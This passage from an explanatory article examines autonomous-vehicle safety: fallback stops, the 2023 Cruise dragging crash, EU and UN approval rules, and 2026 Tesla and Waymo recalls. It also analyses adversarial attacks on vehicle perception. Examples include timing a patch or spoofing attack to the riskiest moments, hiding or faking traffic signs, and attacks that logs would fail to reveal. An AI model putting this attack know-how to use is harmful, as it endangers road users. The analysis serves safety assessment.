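The module could wait for three alarms in a row, which would remove most isolated errors. But if a vehicle needed the whole available distance to stop, the extra 0.2 s would leave it still moving at 6 m/s when it reached the obstacle. Uber's software before the Tempe crash had a one-second braking delay for the same purpose, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

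False takeovers can cause crashes. Suppose a human driver follows the ego vehicle at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m and takes 1.5 s to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for no reason and the driver then brakes equally hard, the car behind hits it at about 34 km/h. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the driver has enough time. But stopping at 2 m/s² takes 56 m instead of 19 m, so the backup must take over much earlier, when many apparent dangers would still have passed without intervention.

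### Choosing where to stop

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* defines a minimal-risk manoeuvre as one that minimises risks in traffic by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. The resulting stable, stationary state is the minimal risk condition. UN documents use the term "mitigated risk condition".

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance for the UN rules, the vehicle might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking space. The best choice depends on what has failed. Stopping in the lane requires little information but can leave the vehicle in fast traffic. Pulling over removes it from traffic but requires a good estimate of its position, the road edge and anyone nearby, which it may no longer have.

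### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle in the next lane. The Cruise vehicle braked hard but ran into her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 11 km/h before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

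In its November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, Cruise attributed the second movement to its collision-detection software, which wrongly classified the impact as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its vehicles to clear the road after some kinds of collision, so the software ordered a pull-over when the vehicle should have stayed still.

Cruise also commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that a camera on the left side of the vehicle had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them or her, and the fallback did not use the camera data it needed.

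Another driver's crash led to the first collision, which the Cruise vehicle had very little time to avoid. The fallback manoeuvre caused the dragging. The vehicle mislabelled the collision, so it drove instead of staying still, and no separate check confirmed that the area in front of and under it was clear. The same manoeuvre might have been sensible after a minor side impact on a busy road.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still in such cases. Staying still is a better default after a possible collision with a person, because the vehicle can move later if a remote assistant or someone at the scene confirms that it is safe. However, a stationary vehicle can block an ambulance or, on a highway, cause another crash.

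### What European and UN rules require

A 2022 European Union regulation sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles before they go on sale. It is in force, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. The 2022 text distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions such as a broken sensor, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, including missed detections, fog, shadows and low sun. The manufacturer has to show that neither kind of hazard creates an unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions.

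UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The forthcoming rules consist of two texts under different treaties, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

Regulation 185 is still called a draft in a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Countries have six months to object, and it fails if more than a fifth of them do. Under that timetable, it can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation doesn't directly bind drivers or manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country has to take it up through its own process and may decline to. The law firm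 Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, test its vehicles on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and record safety data. It must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The draft states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". But it sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology, so a manufacturer doesn't have to use three kinds of sensor, RSS or a Simplex backup if it can justify another design.

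That flexibility suits a field in which methods change quickly, but it also means the result depends on who examines the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warns that, without independent review, they could become paperwork in which the manufacturer alone decides that its vehicle is safe. It asks for objective criteria for comparing automated vehicles with a "competent and careful human driver". The concern is strongest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas European authorities approve them in advance.

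The proposed UN guidance says that the fallback requirements set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. In a comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE pointed out that the text did not require a report if the vehicle stopped in an unsafe place, or if conflicts with other road users occurred on the way to the stop. A crash like Cruise's would still count as a collision, but a near miss with a pedestrian while pulling over might go unreported.

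Reports can also leave out the most important part of a crash. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the October crash did not mention the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Consumer Reports wants every report to state whether the vehicle had started a fallback manoeuvre, whether a relevant system had failed and whether remote staff were involved.

### Standards for natural errors and for attacks

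ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensors aren't good enough for the situation. Engineers look for conditions that trigger these hazards, such as glare that hides a traffic light, then reduce the risk and test the result. They also have to look for unsafe situations nobody has identified yet. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It excludes cyberattacks and leaves hardware and software faults to another standard, ISO 26262.

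UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, covers vehicle cybersecurity. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States is not a party to the treaty behind it. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must also assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle and monitor for attacks. The regulation lists false V2X and satellite-positioning messages among the threats.

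Some distortions don't fall clearly under either ISO 21448 or Regulation 155. A patch on the road that distorts the lane a vehicle detects is a deliberate attack, so it falls outside ISO 21448, but nobody has broken into the vehicle's computers or sent it a false message. A manufacturer could include such patches in its cyber risk assessment under Regulation 155, or treat them as an unusual road marking when it tests perception. If its security and perception teams each assume the other is handling the patches, the safety case may not cover them.

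## How often distortions lead to unsafe driving

When a detector misses a car, the vehicle drives unsafely only if the rest of the system acts on the error, and it crashes only if the traffic leaves too little room to recover.

### From a component error to a collision

The chance that a distortion causes harm through a component error is a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(error) × P(unsafe response | error) × P(harm | unsafe response)

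The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a patch on a lorry parked in a traffic lane makes the camera detector miss the lorry in 90% of approaches. Tracking and the other sensors usually make up for the miss, so the vehicle brakes late in only 5% of those cases. Late braking ends in a collision 10% of the time. The chance of a collision is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.45%, or about one approach in 220. A study that tested only the detector would report that the attack succeeds 90% of the time.

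The 0.45% is an average, and the risk may be concentrated in a few moments. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 approaches, low sun has weakened a second sensor and dense traffic leaves no room to swerve. In those approaches, the chance of late braking is 50% and the chance that late braking ends in a collision is 60%, so the overall chance of a collision is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%. The average is still 0.45% if the risk in the other 99 approaches is about 0.18%. An attacker who can recognise the dangerous approaches and act only then is 60 times more likely than average to cause a collision, with the same patch and the same detector. FusionRipper, the satellite-spoofing attack, gained most of its success by waiting until the victim's filter was relying heavily on satellite data.

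But natural distortions are far more common than attacks. If glare affected a million approaches and caused a collision in one of every 100,000, it would cause ten collisions, while ten attempts at the well-timed attack would cause about three.

### Where errors stop

Zhang and colleagues organised their survey of 121 papers around a diagram they call the System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are physical attacks, errors inside the vehicle's software, and physical results such as a collision. Arrows show how one leads to another, and an arrow can have a condition that must hold for the error to spread further. For example, a patch that hides a car from a camera can cause a missed camera detection, then a missing object, a planning error and a collision. One arrow in this sequence applies only if the vehicle relies on cameras alone, so the error may stop there in a vehicle that also has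 lidar.

Three of the conditions (precision, feasibility and continuity) explain why many attacks affect only the detector. Precision is how accurately an attacker can produce a chosen error, and weather, lighting and unfamiliar hardware reduce it. Zhang and colleagues doubt the feasibility of one attack that distorts lidar scans through false satellite positions, because the attacker would need the victim's lidar data to calculate them. Continuity matters because filters and trackers correct brief errors.

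The condition on distance may be the hardest to meet. A false or missing object makes a vehicle brake hard or crash only if it is close to the vehicle's path. However, nearby objects are harder to fake or hide because they fill more of the camera image and return more lidar points. One attack used physical objects to hide things from some lidars at distances down to 5 m, but it worked less well as the vehicle got closer.

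Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey had been tested under sensor fusion. The published success rates of the other 55 therefore leave out a step that could stop many of them, although attacks can still succeed under fusion if they mislead two sensors at once or target the sensor that dominates the result. Zhang and colleagues also found that misread signs, late detections and false forecasts cause harm only in carefully chosen scenes. In the formula, those attacks may have a high first factor but a very low last one.

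The graph contains no probabilities, so it shows which routes are possible but not how often an error follows them. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. In a review by 15 outside researchers, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty. Each reviewer judged a graph of a paper they had written or knew well, so they were well informed but perhaps not neutral.

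The survey excludes end-to-end driving models and systems built on large general-purpose models, so its conclusions about where errors stop don't necessarily apply to models such as Alpamayo. For example, a separate tracker can fill the gap when a detector misses a car for a few frames, but an end-to-end model may not have one.

### Hiding a stop sign from the whole system

Before 2023, researchers usually judged attacks that hide stop signs or pedestrians by whether the detector missed its target. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three leading attacks on four popular detectors. The tests included the car's tracking, planning and control software, and the car's movement changed what the camera recorded next. The attacks could fool a detector without making the car break a traffic rule. The paper also introduced SysAdv, an attack designed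 around the whole system, which did lead to violations.

The two results can differ. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 15 m/s and needs 26.25 m to stop, as in the earlier braking example. Its detector can normally read the sign from 60 m away.

| Where the attack hides the sign | Share of frames hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 60 m to 30 m | 50% | The car stops in time |
| From 60 m to 20 m | 67% | The car passes the sign at 31 km/h |
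| In two of every three frames, all the way | 67% | The car stops in time |

The shares are based on a constant approach speed, and the last row is also based on a tracker that keeps the sign in memory between detections. An attack that hides the sign in 67% of frames can therefore cause a serious violation or have no effect. An attacker who tries only to maximise the number of missed frames has no reason to target the stretch of road where the car must start braking.

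### Traffic-sign tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first paper to claim a successful attack on a production car. The researchers had no access to the inner workings of the car's software, but the altered speed-limit signs they printed consistently fooled its sign recognition in real driving conditions.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measured attacks from academic research on a larger scale than earlier studies. The attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but this success didn't generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

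The researchers suggest that one major reason is spatial memorisation, which they found to be common in commercial systems. A car with this feature remembers a sign it has read for a stretch of road, even if the camera no longer detects it. To hide a sign, an attack then has to succeed in every frame, whereas a false sign may need to fool the car only once. If each frame is independent and an attack succeeds with probability p, the chances over n frames are:

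hiding a real sign = pⁿ

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If frames were independent, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame would keep it hidden for all 20 frames in only 12% of approaches. An attack with only a 10% chance of creating a false sign in each frame would succeed at least once in 88% of approaches. The actual difference would be smaller because neighbouring frames resemble each other, and a system that waits for several matching detections would be harder to fool with a false sign. The researchers re-examined earlier attacks using new success measures that account for the system's memory of earlier detections.

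A misread sign can lead to unsafe driving only if it affects how the car is driven. In many cars, sign recognition only displays the speed limit to the driver. Zhang and colleagues assume in their graph that a sign attack works only if the vehicle has no map data for the sign. If the car's stored map includes a stop sign, the car could stop even if the camera misses the sign.

### Searching for the rare critical moment

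Engineers can look for dangerous moments through fault injection, which means deliberately changing a value in running software, such as an object's position or a braking command, and observing how the vehicle responds. Choosing these changes at random is inefficient. If one in 100,000 combinations of fault and moment is dangerous, 10,000 random trials have only about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one.

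*ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents DriveFI, a tool that replaces random trials with a guided search. It uses a probabilistic model to predict which faults would leave the vehicle with less free road than it needs to stop. The researchers demonstrated it on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while random injection over several weeks found none.

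The search that found the 561 faults was designed to skip harmless cases, so the count doesn't give a failure rate. The random trials better approximate the effects of ordinary faults. The guided search is closer to what a well-informed attacker could do, though a real attacker would rarely have a model of the victim's software as good as the one DriveFI used. The average risk of 0.45% and the 27% risk at the worst moments differ in the same way.

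### Distorted input and misunderstood input

Records from public roads start with a crash or a dangerous event, and investigators have to work backwards to find its cause. The cause may be a distortion, such as sun glare in a camera's image, but some perception and planning failures occur even when the input is correct. For example, a car may detect deep water and still drive into it.

| Case | Input | Failure | Reported outcome |
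|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla vehicles in poor visibility | Distorted by glare or by fog, dust and similar obscurants | Poor visibility not recognised, or a late warning | Nine crashes, one of them fatal |
| Waymo vehicle on a flooded road, April 2026 | Correct | Slowed but didn't stop | Floodwater swept the empty car away |
| Waymo vehicles at freeway closures, April–May 2026 | No distortion reported | Closure not recognised, or another hazard given priority | Vehicles entered construction zones |
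| Waymo vehicles in closed freeway lanes, October–November 2026 | No distortion reported | Entered closed lanes | No collisions or injuries |
| Waymo vehicle and a traffic officer, May 2026 | Officer briefly out of view | Moved off without permission | One collision |

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras and requires a driver to watch the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when poor visibility degraded the cameras' performance. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this detection software in October 2024, after four reported crashes.

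NHTSA had identified nine crashes by the time it closed the first stage of its investigation in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how poor visibility impaired the cameras while the detection software either didn't recognise the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

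A last-moment alert gives the driver almost no help. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 75 m before braking. NHTSA says in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. The driver is the last safeguard in this system, so when the software fails to report a distortion, it can keep both the software and the driver from responding.

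Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that direct photon counting, its new way of processing raw camera data, eliminated the effect of glare. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed this or in which vehicles, and it has asked whether the technique would have helped in each crash. It also wants the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", although the title doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

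The second stage of the inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). Dividing nine crashes by that number wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because some owners don't use FSD and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The agency has asked Tesla which vehicles have an active subscription and how far they drove each month in each driving mode. Estimating the risk from these distortions would also require the number of miles driven in glare or fog, which those totals wouldn't include.

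The count also depends on NHTSA's definition, which includes only conditions that the vehicle can't clear for itself, so rain that the wipers remove may not qualify. Crashes in ordinary rain or darkness could therefore fall outside the inquiry even if the image was degraded.

### A flooded road and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the vehicle detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt.

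The vehicle had already detected the hazard, but its planner slowed for possibly impassable water instead of stopping, so better sensors wouldn't have solved this problem. As an immediate response, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA asked it to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still under development.

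In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its vehicles failed to recognise freeway ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven of its vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It reports no sensor fault in either set of events and doesn't say how many of the seven Bay Area vehicles made each error.

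Twelve of those thirteen events happened on two days. Vehicles that run the same software can make the same mistake when they meet the same layout of cones or signs. A fleet can therefore have a low average rate of events per mile but a high chance of failure at one location, and the events aren't independent samples of its behaviour.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software on all affected vehicles by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority. It also made vehicles slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which reduces the danger.

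Some cases still occurred after the update. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises a later recall filing that lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's motor vehicle regulator then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One vehicle had tried to get around a police car deliberately slowing the traffic. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

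On 19 November, Waymo filed this recall and another about officers who direct traffic by hand. Both cover 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The second recall followed a collision on 8 May. AutoSpies reports that the vehicle stopped when an officer told it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the vehicle drove on and hit another vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

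The sensors worked properly in that case, but their view was incomplete. A tracker can keep a hidden car in memory for a second or two, whereas an officer's instruction to stop applies until the officer changes it. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

Waymo says in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that its vehicles perform better than comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduce crashes that cause injuries. That could be true despite these failures, because a few events barely change an average over many millions of miles. But the claim is about overall harm and doesn't show how often a vehicle responds wrongly to a flood, a closed lane or a distorted sensor reading.

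### What crash reports leave out

American carmakers must report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact. These reports identify crashes that investigators should examine, but they don't establish what the system contributed. They can include crashes in which the driver had already taken over, and they exclude near misses.

Public versions of the reports can also omit the details needed to find a cause. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped on freeways in Arizona and Florida, and other vehicles hit them. Both Tesla drivers died. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports. The Florida report lists the driving system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software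 version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

The cars may have braked for obstacles that didn't exist, which would make the crashes possible examples of distorted or misinterpreted input. They may also have stopped because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill, in which case stopping could have been the intended fallback. Popa (2026) also notes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops. Without those reasons, outsiders can't include either crash in an estimate of how often distortions cause harm.

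For some crashes, investigators don't yet know whether the automated system was driving. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, but investigators hadn't independently confirmed his account. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was active.

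Official recall reports contain more explanation, but they also have gaps. The filings on the flood and the freeway construction zones leave the cause field blank, although other fields explain part of what happened. Cruise's first reports on its October 2023 crash left out the dragging. None of these records includes a count of the distortions that vehicles handled safely, so they can't be used to estimate the first two probabilities in the formula.

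### Have attackers targeted robotaxis on public roads?

None of the NHTSA filings on Waymo's 2026 recalls or Tesla's visibility crashes attributes an event to a malicious sensor attack. The Tesla inquiry concerns natural glare, fog and dust. The filings don't rule out attacks on robotaxis in service, because they cover only a few types of failure and investigators weren't looking for attacks.

People have interfered with robotaxis in simpler ways. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This exploited the vehicles' cautious response to a real obstacle and involved no false sensor data.

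A subtle attack could be hard to recognise afterwards. If an attack hid a pedestrian from the vehicle for two seconds, a log that stores only detected objects would show a gap that dirt, glare or an ordinary detection error could also have caused. Investigators would need the raw camera images, lidar returns or satellite signals from just before the event to tell these causes apart. A vehicle that overwrites this data after a trip without a crash would also erase evidence of failed attacks.
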